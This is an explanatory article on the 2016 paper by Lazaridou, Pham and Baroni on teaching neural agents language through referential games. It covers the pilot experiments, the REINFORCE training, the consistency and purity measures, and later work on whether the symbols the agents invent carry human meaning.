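# "Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning" (2016) by Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni

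## Before May 2016: the case against learning language only from text

*Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) is a research paper by Angeliki Lazaridou, Nghia The Pham and Marco Baroni, who were then at the University of Trento in Italy. They propose that computer programs learn language by having to communicate with one another to complete a task, whereas most programs at the time learned from large collections of human text. In a first trial, two neural networks played a guessing game with pictures. The networks learned to win, though partly by using a code with no human meaning.

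Language software in 2016 mostly learned from fixed data. To build a translation system, researchers gathered sentences with their translations and adjusted a model until its output came close to those translations. Parsers, which recover the grammatical structure of a sentence, learned from sentences that annotators marked up by hand. Lazaridou and colleagues call such systems "passive learners". Passive learning here means learning from a fixed collection of text or labelled examples, without acting on anyone or anything. A model that learns to predict the next word of a book is also passive, even though nobody has labelled the book.

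An agent is a program that acts and receives a numerical reward for the results. In reinforcement learning, the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward, and a learning rule then adjusts the agent so that it can expect more reward in future. Nobody shows it the correct action. Programs that had recently mastered Atari games and the board game Go learned at least partly this way, and Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni cite them as part of a revival of interest in game playing.

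### Signalling games and talking robots

The paper uses a referential game, in which a speaker sends a message so that a listener can pick out one object among several. Both players see the same two pictures, a target and a distractor, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker sends one symbol from a fixed list of symbols that have no meaning at the start. The listener then chooses a picture, and both players score a point if the choice is right.

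Philosophers had studied games of this kind for decades. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis set out to answer W. V. Quine, who doubted that language could rest on convention. Conventions seem to require agreement, and the first speakers could not have agreed on anything without already having a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates the absurdity by quoting Bertrand Russell, who described "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" meeting to agree to call a cow a cow. Lewis replied that people need no agreement if they share an interest in coordinating and each adjusts to what the others do.

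Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, describe the sender-receiver model. The speaker can see the state of the world but can only produce signs, while the listener sees only the signs but can act. Both get a payoff that depends on how well the act matches the state. The speaker needs a rule for choosing signs based on the state, and the listener needs a rule for choosing acts based on the signs. Their example is Paul Revere's lantern code from the American Revolution, in which one lantern in the church tower meant the British were coming by land and two meant they were coming by sea. Once both sides follow the code, neither can do better by changing its own rule alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

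The opposite code, with two lanterns for land, would have worked equally well. With *n* states, *n* signs and one right act for each state, there are *n*! perfect codes (six for three states, 24 for four), all equally good. There are also useless equilibria. If the speaker always sends the same sign, the listener does best to ignore it, and again neither gains by changing alone. Both facts also apply to machines. Reward can favour a code that works over one that fails, but it doesn't favour a working code that resembles English over other working codes.

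Lewis assumed rational players who know a lot about each other. Brian Skyrms later showed that signalling can evolve by natural selection, without such knowledge, and noted that trial-and-error learning has a similar dynamic. This extension makes the model relevant to neural networks.

Luc Steels had already tried something similar with robots, in an installation that opened in Antwerp in June 1999 and is described in *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015). Robots with swivelling cameras looked at coloured shapes on a white board. One robot chose a shape and said a word, and the other turned its camera towards its guess. After a failure, the speaker pointed at the right shape and both revised their vocabularies. The robots began with no words or categories and invented both. For instance, "malewina" stood for something high up, at the extreme left and not very red. Their success rate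 rose to almost 100%. Visitors could also log in and teach the robots words, and Steels reports that the robots' language became closer to a human one the more they dealt with people.

Lazaridou and colleagues take Steels's experiment as a warning, because robots left to themselves developed a language quite unlike ours. Steels programmed the procedures his robots used to form categories and to repair their vocabularies after a failure. Lazaridou and colleagues' agents started with a ready-made visual system, but they had to learn to use symbols from the reward alone.

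### The argument and its premises

Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni want to build agents that can converse with people and help them. They observe that conversation works by "an active and incremental updating of the speakers' knowledge states". For example, someone who asks for "the mug" and hears "which one?" learns that there is more than one mug and now has to specify which they want. A passive learner only extracts regularities from a record of language. They grant that this is a good way to learn general statistical associations, but it is far from what speakers do. Agents meant for conversation should therefore have communication at the core of their training.

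Baroni had made the same point a few months earlier in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015). The paper describes communication as inherently interactive, because the learner can ask for an explanation and the teacher can adapt to the question. It compares studying in a group with reading a book alone.

Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni take their theory of meaning from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which they summarise as the view that meaning derives from usage. In the game, a symbol acquires its meaning from the rounds it helps to win, and the agents may settle on any interpretation that works. The appeal to Wittgenstein is apt, but it also implies a limit on what the agents can learn. If use fixes meaning, a symbol used only to separate two pictures in a laboratory game has no meaning beyond that game, whereas the human word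 "red" also gets its meaning from its use with traffic lights, wine and embarrassment.

Learning through interaction was not a new idea in 2016, so Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni had to explain why existing methods were inadequate. One method is to have a person interact with the system as it learns. Their examples are robots that learn from people and SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program of about 1970, which discussed and moved simulated toy blocks at a user's typed request. (SHRDLU is an odd choice, since Winograd wrote most of its abilities by hand.) They object that this method does not scale, because a person has to take part at every step of training. This was a serious objection at the time. In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) trained simulated cars to cross a junction without colliding. The training took about 8.6 million rounds,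 far too many for a human partner.

The *Roadmap*'s solution was a scripted teacher, which doesn't tire as a human would. Its Teacher is a program that sets tasks for a Learner, keeps a small set of expected responses for each task, and gives a reward only if the Learner's behaviour exactly matches one of them. It can answer questions only from a fixed list of expressions. Lazaridou and colleagues object that this merely moves the manual engineering from the learner to the teacher. Mikolov and colleagues had already conceded that their Learner would acquire only a "very impoverished version of natural language". They argued that the script had to teach the machine how to learn, and that human users would supply the rest of the language later. They also mentioned, but did not explore, the possibility of training several Learners at once and encouraging them to communicate with each other.

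In the 2016 paper, the agents are each other's environment. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni imagine an agent that needs an object held by another agent. It asks in various ways and gets the object only when it has made itself understood. No human teacher or script has to judge the wording, because receiving the object shows that the request worked. They then imagine a community of agents that take turns at different tasks, sometimes cooperating and sometimes competing in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

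The paper gives too little support for the competitive part of this account. Lewis's model assumes common interest, and in a strictly zero-sum game a speaker has no reason to send a message that helps the listener. Competing agents would need some shared interest, or allies, for language to be useful to them. The experiment used only a cooperative game.

The proposal reduces human labour, though people still have to design the tasks. It also has a drawback that comparison with other methods tends to hide. Two untrained networks bring no human language into the training, whereas a human teacher does, and so, in a crude way, does a script. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni knew this, and concluded that tying the agents' symbols to the meanings of human words would be crucial.

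Lazaridou and colleagues say explicitly that they do not want to abandon passive learning from text, though readers sometimes take the paper as a call to do so. They expect large-scale statistical learning to teach agents to form grammatical sentences, recognise kinds of objects and give generic descriptions of scenes, and they close with a plan to combine it with games. They argue that interaction is required for tasks that "only make sense within a communicative setup", such as referring to a particular thing, asking a good question or answering one.

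### Whether recorded conversation is enough

That last step has a gap, because a task may make sense only in conversation and still be learnable from records of conversation. Transcripts contain questions and their answers, misunderstandings and their repairs, and descriptions that a listener did or did not follow. A passive learner can therefore find regularities in interaction by training on transcripts.

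*Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* cites Weston's *Dialog-based Language Learning* (2016) in support, and that paper contains evidence on this point. Weston begins with a similar complaint, that humans don't learn from fixed sets of labelled examples. He built short dialogues in which a teacher tells a little story ("John moved to the bathroom"), asks where John is, and replies to a student's answer. The student was a fixed program that answered correctly 50%, 10% or 1% of the time, depending on the dataset. The model being trained never spoke to the teacher. It was trained on the finished dialogues, and in the most interesting condition it learned by predicting what the teacher would say next.

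This worked well. In one version, the model received no reward, but the teacher gave the correct answer after a mistake. The model later answered 98% to 100% of new questions correctly, even when the recorded student had almost always been wrong. The accuracy of a model that imitated the student's answers fell from 90% to 19% as the student got worse. Weston explains that a model cannot predict whether the teacher will approve of an answer unless it has some idea of the right one.

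The result has limits. When the teacher said only "right" or "wrong", accuracy dropped to 30% with the worst student. On a larger set of questions about films, the version without reward scored between 53% and 60%. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (November 2016) points out that Weston used pre-built datasets and scripted teacher feedback. Real conversation is much less regular. Still, a passive learner in the experiment worked out from a transcript what the teacher was trying to get across, which is enough to refute the strong claim that such lessons need live interaction.

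Transcripts don't contain replies to the learner's own mistakes. They record how people reacted to someone else's words, so they include few reactions to the kinds of mistakes that machines make but people rarely do. How much this matters is an empirical question that depends on how large and varied the transcripts are. Models trained on text later got much further with conversation than the 2016 argument would suggest.

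### Other work of the same months

Several groups were training neural networks to communicate in the first half of 2016, mostly for other purposes. In February, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) published *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks*, which reported what they believed to be the first case of deep reinforcement learning producing a communication protocol. In one of their riddles, prisoners stand in a line, each wearing a red or a blue hat. Each sees the hats in front, hears the answers from behind and must name the colour of his own hat. The best plan is for the first prisoner to answer to signal whether he sees an odd or even number of blue hats, so that the others can work out their own colours. The learned behaviour matched this plan every time with three or five agents, in 80% of cases with eight, and in 53% with twelve.

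*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a second paper by the same team, Foerster, Assael and colleagues, explains why such learning is hard. A useful message earns a reward only if the listener already interprets it correctly. Otherwise, the speaker learns to stop sending it. To address this, the team let the agents exchange real-valued signals during training, so that corrections to the listener's network could flow back into the speaker's. In a game where agents had to convey handwritten digits one bit at a time, agents trained this way developed a binary code, while agents that learned from reward alone failed. The Trento agents, whose speaker picks a single symbol at random from learned probabilities, had to learn without such signals.

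Sukhbaatar and colleagues went further and dropped discrete symbols from their main system. Each agent receives a list of numbers, the average of the other agents' internal states, and acts on it. In one test, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 had to pull five different levers without seeing who else was playing. After training by reward, they covered 94% of the levers, compared with 59% for agents that could not communicate. The task did not require messages that a person could read. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni wanted agents that talk to people, so for them a code that only the agents understand would be at best a partial success.

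Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni started from a system they had presented in March. *The red one!* (2016) trained a network on pairs of objects, each with a list of the properties that tell the two apart. For a cat and a sofa, the list shows that one of them has a tail and one has a cushion. The network was never given a list of the properties of cats, but it learned them from many such comparisons about as well as a network trained on the properties directly. In a small trial, two people (one of them an author) saw 100 pairs of pictures, each with the network's top-scoring property, and had to say which picture it referred to. They agreed with each other on 78 pairs, which the authors counted as successful reference.

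The May paper's main example of a skill that requires interaction is referring, but the March system had learned something about referring from labels alone, without a listener. Those labels still came from people, who had recorded the properties of hundreds of kinds of objects by hand. Lazaridou and colleagues had also chosen this form of training with a replacement in mind. They noted that a measure of success in communication, such as whether a second agent picked the right object, could later replace the labels, and they made that change two months later.

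## May 2016: the pilot experiment and the code the agents invented

Lazaridou and colleagues tested their proposal on a small scale, in what they call a set of pilot experiments. Lazaridou's doctoral thesis, *From predictive to interactive multimodal language learning* (2016), which Baroni supervised, lists learning between two agents as "on-going work". The pilot had to show that the agents could develop a code at all, and it let the researchers examine that code.

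### One round of the game

Both agents receive the same two vectors rather than the pictures themselves. Each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers, produced from one picture by a vision network that has already learned to recognise images. For photographs, Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni used VGG, a standard image-recognition network of the time. For drawings of shapes, they trained a smaller network, AlexNet, to recognise pairs of properties. The vectors therefore reflected categories that people had chosen.

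The speaker first multiplies each picture's vector by a table of weights, which gives a number for how active each symbol is for that picture. With 100 symbols, the table holds 409,600 weights. Next, a small network, shared by all symbols, takes a symbol's activities for the target and the distractor and returns a score for how well the symbol separates them. Finally, the speaker turns the scores into probabilities and draws one symbol at random with those probabilities. The design comes from *The red one!*, the authors' March system.

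The listener is simpler. It uses its own table of weights to compute how active the received symbol is for each picture. The picture with the higher activity gets the higher probability, and the listener samples its choice from these probabilities. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni gave the agents separate tables so that each could interpret the pictures in its own way. Fur might activate a symbol in the speaker and pointed ears might activate it in the listener, and the pair would still win whenever the two features occurred together.

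The listener's choice is always a comparison. Let **u** be its weights for the received symbol, and **v**₁ and **v**₂ the vectors of the two pictures. With the usual formula for turning two scores into probabilities (the softmax),

P(picture 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−**u** · (**v**₁ − **v**₂))).

The listener uses only the difference between the two pictures, so it can detect whether one is furrier than the other but not whether either is furry.

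### Learning from the score

The reward *R* is 1 if the listener picks the target and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the loss −E[*R*], the negative of the expected reward, which maximises the chance of winning a round. For a given pair of pictures, let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the speaker sends symbol *a*, and *q*(*a*) the probability that the listener then picks the target. The expected reward is the sum of *p*(*a*)*q*(*a*) over all symbols.

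Neither agent can calculate this sum, because neither knows the other's probabilities. They learn from sampled rounds with REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams introduced. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, changes each weight *w* after a round by

Δ*w* = α (*r* − *b*) ∂ln *g* / ∂*w*.

Here *g* is the probability the agent gave the action it took, and the derivative gives the direction to move the weight to make that action more likely. The reward is *r*, the step size is α, and *b* is an optional baseline, the level of reward that counts as neutral. Lazaridou and colleagues mention no baseline. With *b* = 0, the weights change only after a won round, and the change makes both the speaker's symbol and the listener's choice more likely when similar pictures come up again.

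Williams proved that the average of these changes points in the direction in which expected reward increases. A small case shows how. Suppose there are two symbols, and the speaker sends symbol 1 with probability *p* = 0.6. The listener picks the target 70% of the time after symbol 1 and 20% of the time after symbol 2. The pair wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50% of rounds. If *p* itself is the weight to adjust, the derivative is 1/*p* after symbol 1 and −1/(1 − *p*) after symbol 2. Averaged over wins and losses, and leaving out α, the change is

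0.6 × 0.7 × (1/0.6) − 0.4 × 0.2 × (1/0.4) = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

The expected reward, 0.7*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), rises with *p* at exactly this rate. The speaker becomes more likely to choose symbol 1 without access to the listener's probabilities.

The same calculation shows the difficulty that Foerster and colleagues describe. While the listener is still guessing, the two terms nearly cancel, so the speaker has little to learn from. Learning has to build on chance differences in the starting weights.

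Williams's proof assumes that the rules producing the reward stay fixed. They don't stay fixed for either agent alone, because its partner keeps changing. The proof still applies if the two agents are treated as one network with two random steps and a shared reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the pair will reach the best code.

### Three sets of pictures

The authors built three datasets, and trained and tested a separate pair of agents on each.

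- **ReferIt** uses photographs from ReferItGame, in which people had described objects for other players. Target and distractor are two regions of the same photograph.
- **Objects** covers 100 kinds of things, such as animals and furniture. The target and distractor are always of different kinds, and the photographs come from the ImageNet collection.
- **Shapes** consists of drawings of single figures with 18 possible properties: three shapes, eight border colours, three sizes, and two positions along each axis.

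Each pair of pictures also has reference labels. In ReferIt, these are words that people used for the target but not for the distractor. In Objects, the label is the name of the target, and in Shapes, the labels are the properties that the target has and the distractor lacks. The agents never received these labels, which were used only for the analysis afterwards.

Training ran for 3,500 iterations of 32 games, or 112,000 games. The agents began to communicate effectively after about 500 iterations, or 16,000 games, and eventually solved the task on all three datasets. Smaller vocabularies made learning faster, though not always better. The test scenes were new combinations of pictures, but the agents may have seen the individual pictures in training. The results therefore show that the codes worked for new pairs, but are weaker evidence that they would work for new pictures.

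### Two symbols were almost enough

As a check, Lazaridou and colleagues cut the vocabulary to two symbols. The agents learned faster than before and came close to 100% success. This looked suspicious, because no one could reliably distinguish every pair of objects using only two English words.

To pick one of two pictures, the listener needs only the answer to one yes-or-no question. That answer is one bit of information, which is exactly what a choice between two symbols carries. The agents must share a question that both can answer from the pictures. For example, "Is feature 3 higher in the target?" works for any two pictures that differ in feature 3. "Is the target the first picture?" does not work, because the listener applies the same weights to both pictures and cannot respond to their order.

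Lazaridou and colleagues inspected the speaker's weights and found a code of this kind. The agents were comparing low-level numbers in the image vectors, and the symbols did not mean anything like "red" or "cat". The researchers call this "cheating" but concede that it is the best strategy with two symbols. The reward did not penalise it, and the listener's design even favours it, since the listener can only compare. When the two values are close, the listener's choice is little better than chance, which may explain why accuracy fell a few per cent short of perfect.

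Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni liken the code to a conceptual pact, a term from the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) for an agreement between conversation partners to use an expression in their own way. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from games with abstract shapes. A player may begin with "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" and later say only "the dinosaur", which the partner understands because of their shared history.

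The agents' code only partly resembles a human pact. Both are improvised and belong to one pair of players. But human partners already share a language, usually make a pact about one particular object, and can renegotiate it. The agents had no earlier language, their two symbols together covered every object, and only further training could change the meanings stored in their weights.

Models trained on human text have the opposite problem from the 2016 agents, which had a private code but no common language. Wang and colleagues compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs in a game of describing shapes. They also built artificial pairs by matching rounds from two different pairs that had described the same target at a similar stage. Among humans, real partners shared more wording than artificial ones. For GPT-5, the overlap was close to the maximum in both real and artificial pairs,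 so shared history had no measurable effect on it. The GPT-5 pairs had a common language but formed no pacts. They found the target in 95% of rounds but used about 129 words per round, against 21 for the human pairs.

Pressure to be brief seems to matter here. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained models that handle both images and text on simulated reference games, favouring the shortest description that led a listener model to the right picture. With human listeners and photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter over a game while success rose. When training favoured success alone, messages grew 7% longer. In the 2016 game every message was one symbol long, so the agents could not shorten their messages. The pressure came instead from having only two symbols, and with no human language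 to shorten, the agents developed a code that compared raw features.

### Measuring whether a symbol keeps its meaning

Lazaridou and colleagues wanted a code that would be useful outside the game, so they asked whether a larger vocabulary led to more general meanings. They reasoned that a symbol with a stable meaning should not be used both to pick out a picture and to rule it out. If "red" picks out X when Y is the distractor, then X is red, so "red" should never pick out Z when X is the distractor.

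The two-symbol code breaks this rule. Suppose the agents compare a feature whose value is 0.7 in picture X, 0.4 in Y and 0.9 in Z. Symbol 1 means "higher in the target" and symbol 2 means "lower in the target". Three pictures give six ordered pairs:

| Target | Distractor | Values | Symbol sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 0.7 and 0.4 | 1 |
| X | Z | 0.7 and 0.9 | 2 |
| Y | X | 0.4 and 0.7 | 2 |
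| Y | Z | 0.4 and 0.9 | 2 |
| Z | X | 0.9 and 0.7 | 1 |
| Z | Y | 0.9 and 0.4 | 1 |

The listener can win all six rounds, but symbol 1 indicates X in the first row and Z rather than X in the fifth.

The authors' measure, referential inconsistency, counts such clashes. For each picture *i*, let *R*(*i*) be the set of symbols the speaker sent when *i* was the target, and *C*(*i*) the set it sent when *i* was the distractor. For a symbol *a*,

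RI(*a*) = (number of pictures with *a* in both *R*(*i*) and *C*(*i*)) / (number of pictures with *a* in at least one of them).

In the example, symbol 1 occurs with X and Z as targets and with X and Y as distractors. Only X is in both groups, and three pictures are in at least one, so RI is 1/3. It is also 1/3 for symbol 2. RI rises with the number of pictures. With *n* pictures, all of different value and paired in every order, each symbol occurs with every picture except the highest and the lowest as both target and distractor, so RI is (*n* − 2)/*n*, or 0.98 for 100 pictures.

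The published results give the share of symbols in use whose RI is above zero:

| Vocabulary | ReferIt | Objects | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 symbols | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 symbols | 0.0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that agents with 100 symbols largely use them consistently. The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because they report no chance level. If a speaker picks symbols at random, and a picture appears once as the target and once as the distractor, the speaker will use the same symbol both times with probability 1/2 if it has two symbols and 1/100 if it has 100. A larger vocabulary therefore produces fewer clashes, whatever the symbols mean. Wang and colleagues built their artificial pairs to deal with a similar problem, since two speakers who describe the same things will share words even if they have never interacted. Lazaridou and colleagues could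 have obtained a baseline by shuffling the speaker's symbols among the rounds and recomputing the measure.

Even a low score against a proper baseline would leave the meaning open. Agents with 100 symbols could compare 50 low-level features, with one symbol for "higher" and one for "lower" in each case, and use every symbol too rarely to produce many clashes. A symbol could also respond to a number in the image vector that corresponds to nothing a person would notice, and do so with perfect consistency. (Later experiments found that such agents can communicate even about noise.)

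The measure also penalises some ordinary language, as Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni point out. "The smiling one" picks out the Mona Lisa when she is next to a frowning face, but the other picture when she is next to a broad grin. The measure therefore treats "smiling" as inconsistent, even though the word is meaningful. Because a high score cannot distinguish a private code from a relative adjective, they had to inspect the weights to identify the two-symbol code.

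They tried two more ways to find human meanings in the symbols. In one, they paired each symbol with the reference label that most often accompanied it, allowing each label only one symbol. They found that the speaker left part of its vocabulary unused, so some symbols either had several meanings or had meanings the labels did not capture. A forced pairing always matches symbols to labels, so the match alone is weak evidence that the symbols have those meanings.

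The other attempt used the Objects dataset. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni counted how often the speaker used each symbol for each kind of object, then compared the counts. Apples and pears, for example, count as similar if the speaker uses much the same symbols for both. The chart of similarities showed no structure when the objects were in random order, but a faint pattern appeared along the diagonal when they were sorted by category, with appliances together and fruits together. The paper claims only that the symbols reflect the categories to some degree. Even this may come more from the vision network than from the game. A network trained to recognise objects tends to give similar vectors to similar things, so a code based on raw features of those vectors would inherit some of the grouping.

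### A plan modelled on AlphaGo

Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that researchers must keep such agents from "drifting" into a language of their own. They look for a remedy in AlphaGo, the Go program Google DeepMind presented in January. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network on 30 million positions to predict human moves. They then had a copy of it play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it by a rule of the same form as REINFORCE, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The adjusted copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network, which had only learned to imitate humans.

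The plan was to combine both kinds of learning in the agents. The speaker would learn to predict words in large collections of text, which needs no hand-made labels. The listener would learn to retrieve images, and so to connect the word "cat" with pictures of cats. Both would keep playing the game, so that success still taught the speaker which description to choose. Text alone doesn't teach the speaker which pictures the word "cat" fits, but with a listener that already knows, the speaker can be rewarded for saying "cat" when the picture shows one.

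Go is a misleading model in one respect, because a Go program only has to win, while agents meant to talk with people also have to use human language. A Go move that no human would play is an improvement if it wins. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, reported that a later version of AlphaGo, which learned without any human games, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Human games had been a useful start, but the program didn't need them. The plan for the agents therefore depends on how strongly the text and image tasks keep their language close to human language when the game favors departing from it, and the paper sets no weights for the two.

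Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni did not test the plan in May. In December, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni changed the game in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) to bring the symbols closer to properties that people recognise, and tried a simple way of tying them to natural language.

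## December 2016 to 2018: do the agents' symbols mean anything to people?

In the December paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2017, Lazaridou and colleagues asked what kind of game leads agents to a code that people can understand. They kept the pilot's rules but used photographs of 463 kinds of things instead of 100, and ran training for 50,000 iterations instead of 3,500. Psychologists had already sorted the 463 kinds into 20 broader categories, such as weapons and mammals, so the researchers could judge the symbols against human categories.

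Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni built two speakers, both of which begin by converting each picture's vector into a shorter list of 50 numbers. The "informed" speaker then compares the target's list with the distractor's, position by position. The "agnostic" speaker gets the two lists joined end to end and has to learn which numbers belong together. In principle it could learn any code that the informed speaker can, so a difference between their codes would come from what each learns most easily.

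### Purity

With a vocabulary of 100 symbols, the informed speaker won every test game and used 38 symbols. The agnostic speaker won 99% and used only two. To find out whether the symbols followed human categories, the researchers assigned each kind of object to the symbol the speaker sent most often for it. They then measured purity, the share of objects that belong to the commonest category within their symbol's group:

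purity = (1/*N*) Σₖ maxⱼ *n*ₖⱼ.

Here *N* is the number of kinds of object, and *n*ₖⱼ is the number of those kinds that belong to category *j* and are assigned to symbol *k*. Suppose one symbol covers cows, horses, dogs and guns, and another covers apples, pears, boats and hammers. The first group has three mammals and the second has two fruits, so purity is 5/8, or 62.5%.

Purity was 41% for the informed speaker and 19% for the agnostic one. This comparison favors the informed speaker because purity tends to rise with the number of symbols. A speaker with a separate symbol for every kind of object would score 100% regardless of what it had learned. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore also computed the purity of random assignments, a baseline the pilot had lacked. The informed speaker's purity was 23 percentage points above that baseline.

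They thought the agnostic speaker's two symbols roughly meant "living" and "non-living". But if a speaker only names the target's group, the listener has to guess whenever both pictures come from the same group. With two equal groups, this happens in about half of all games, so the agents can win at most about 75%. Agents that win 99% must also be comparing the pictures, as the pilot's two-symbol agents did.

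### Different pictures of the same things

Lazaridou and colleagues then changed the game to block such comparisons by showing the two agents different photographs of the same kinds of things. If the target was a dog, the speaker might see a Chihuahua and the listener a Boston terrier. Their distractors also matched only in kind. Because agents can only coordinate on information they both have, a code based on the brightness of one corner of the photograph should fail, but a code based on being a dog should still work.

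The informed speaker again won every test game, now with 43 symbols and a purity of 45%. The researchers took the small rise in purity as a sign of more general meanings, and found the change clearer in a chart of which symbols went with which objects. But the chance level rose too, and the margin over it fell from 23 points to 21. With a vocabulary of 10 symbols, the margin grew from 17 points to 19, so the new game made almost no difference on this measure.

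### Teaching the speaker some English

The third experiment was a first, reduced test of the plan modelled on AlphaGo. The speaker learned to name objects but not to predict text, and the listener had no extra training. At each step, the speaker was equally likely to play the game or to name the object in a photograph. It chose the name from 100 English labels, and training corrected its mistakes directly. Both tasks used the same layer for encoding pictures, so what the speaker learned about names could carry over to the game.

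The agents still reached full success. The speaker now used 88 symbols, and purity rose to 70%, 37 points above chance. The speaker had been taught the target's label in 632 test pairs, and it sent the symbol for that label in 47% of them, compared with 1% by chance. In the rest, it sent a different symbol but usually still won the game, because the reward did not depend on using the right name.

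Lazaridou and colleagues then tested the agents' code on people. They trained a speaker on the same labels but had it play with regions of photographs from ReferItGame, most of which showed nothing it had a name for. They took 298 pairs, translated each symbol into its English label, and asked ten people per pair which picture the word suited better. People picked the speaker's target 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The descriptions that ReferItGame's human players had given included at least one of the 100 taught words in only 8% of the pairs.

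In one pair, the speaker sent "dolphin" for a stretch of open sea, and all ten people made the connection and chose the sea. For a patch of land it sent "fence", and eight of ten chose correctly. The researchers compare this to metonymy, the use of a word for something connected with its usual meaning, as when "the crown" means the monarch. A simpler explanation is that photographs of dolphins show a lot of water, so the network associated the label with water as much as with the animal.

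This is the best evidence in the paper that people could use the code, but the 298 pairs all came from rounds that the artificial listener had won, which probably made them easier than average. The researchers also did not test a speaker trained on labels alone, so the result does not show how much the game contributed.

### Agents that can talk about noise

Baroni returned to the first two games with Diane Bouchacourt, a colleague at Facebook's AI laboratory. In *How agents see things* (2018), they rebuilt both games with the informed speaker and trained each 100 times from different starting weights. They studied how the agents represented the pictures internally, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at which symbols agents used.

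Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni computed how similar each pair of pictures was according to the speaker's internal numbers, the listener's internal numbers, and the original image vectors from the vision network. They then correlated these three lists of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that two lists rank all the pairs in the same order. In successful runs of the same-picture game, the speaker's and listener's lists correlated at 0.98, but each correlated with the list from the image vectors at only 0.33. The two agents had come to represent the pictures in nearly the same way, which differed from the way the vision network represented them.

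Some of the changes were bizarre. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 for the speaker, while that between a telephone and a cabin in a field rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

In both games, the agents' representations of pictures of the same kind became less alike on average. This is evidence against a harmless explanation for why the representations moved away from the input, which is that the agents stopped distinguishing one dog from another because they never had to. If that were the reason, the representations should have become more alike.

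Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the image vectors with lists of random numbers. These had no objects in them at all, yet the agents continued to communicate:

| Trained on | Tested on same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents trained on different pictures did better on noise than on new photographs in their own game, though the noise test was easier in one way because both agents received identical inputs. Their game was also hard to learn, with only 19 of the 100 runs reaching 80% success, compared with 96 for the same-picture game. The December paper had reported complete success for the informed speaker, but its test pairs were made the same way as its training pairs, whereas Bouchacourt and Baroni used photographs the agents had not seen.

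In a last test, Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni swapped the target and distractor in 1,000 pairs of noise inputs. The speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of the pairs, which they took as evidence that the agents compare the two inputs instead of naming a stable property of one. The test adds little to the noise result, because if the symbol stays the same after the swap, the listener will tend to choose the same input both times and lose one of the two rounds. Agents that win 95% of rounds must therefore change the symbol in roughly 90% of pairs or more, whatever kind of code they use. Keeping the target and changing the distractor would have been more informative, since a speaker that names the target has no reason to change its symbol.

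Success on noise does not strictly prove that the agents lacked concepts either. Two people asked which of two clouds looks more like a dog might often agree, and both know what a dog is. The avocados are harder to explain if the agents had concepts. Together, the results show that success and purity do not justify the December paper's conclusion that the symbols captured "general conceptual properties" and not low-level ones. Agents can win without concepts, and purity can exceed chance because a code may carry over some grouping from the vision network, as in the pilot.

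Lazaridou and Baroni accepted the result in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020). They write that agents develop a code sufficient for their task, and that hoping for further desirable properties is "wishful thinking". Bouchacourt and Baroni did not repeat the labelling experiment, so it is unaffected. In that experiment, the human meanings came from the labels, and people tested the outcome directly.

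### What makes a code more like human language

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, had already reached a similar conclusion with a conversation game. One agent sees an object with a colour, a shape and a line style, each with four possible values, so there are 64 objects. The other agent has to find out two of these properties in two rounds of question and answer. The agents always learned to solve the game for the objects used in training. Their success with new objects depended on how little freedom they had:

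| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers earlier rounds | Success with new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, like a serial number, so the agents had no agreed pair for a new object. With 12 answer symbols, an answer's meaning depended on the round. The agents developed something like words only when the answerer had four symbols and no memory. They then used one question symbol for each property, and answers kept their meaning. This took a lot of help from the designers, who matched the number of symbols to the three properties and four values of the agents' artificial world.

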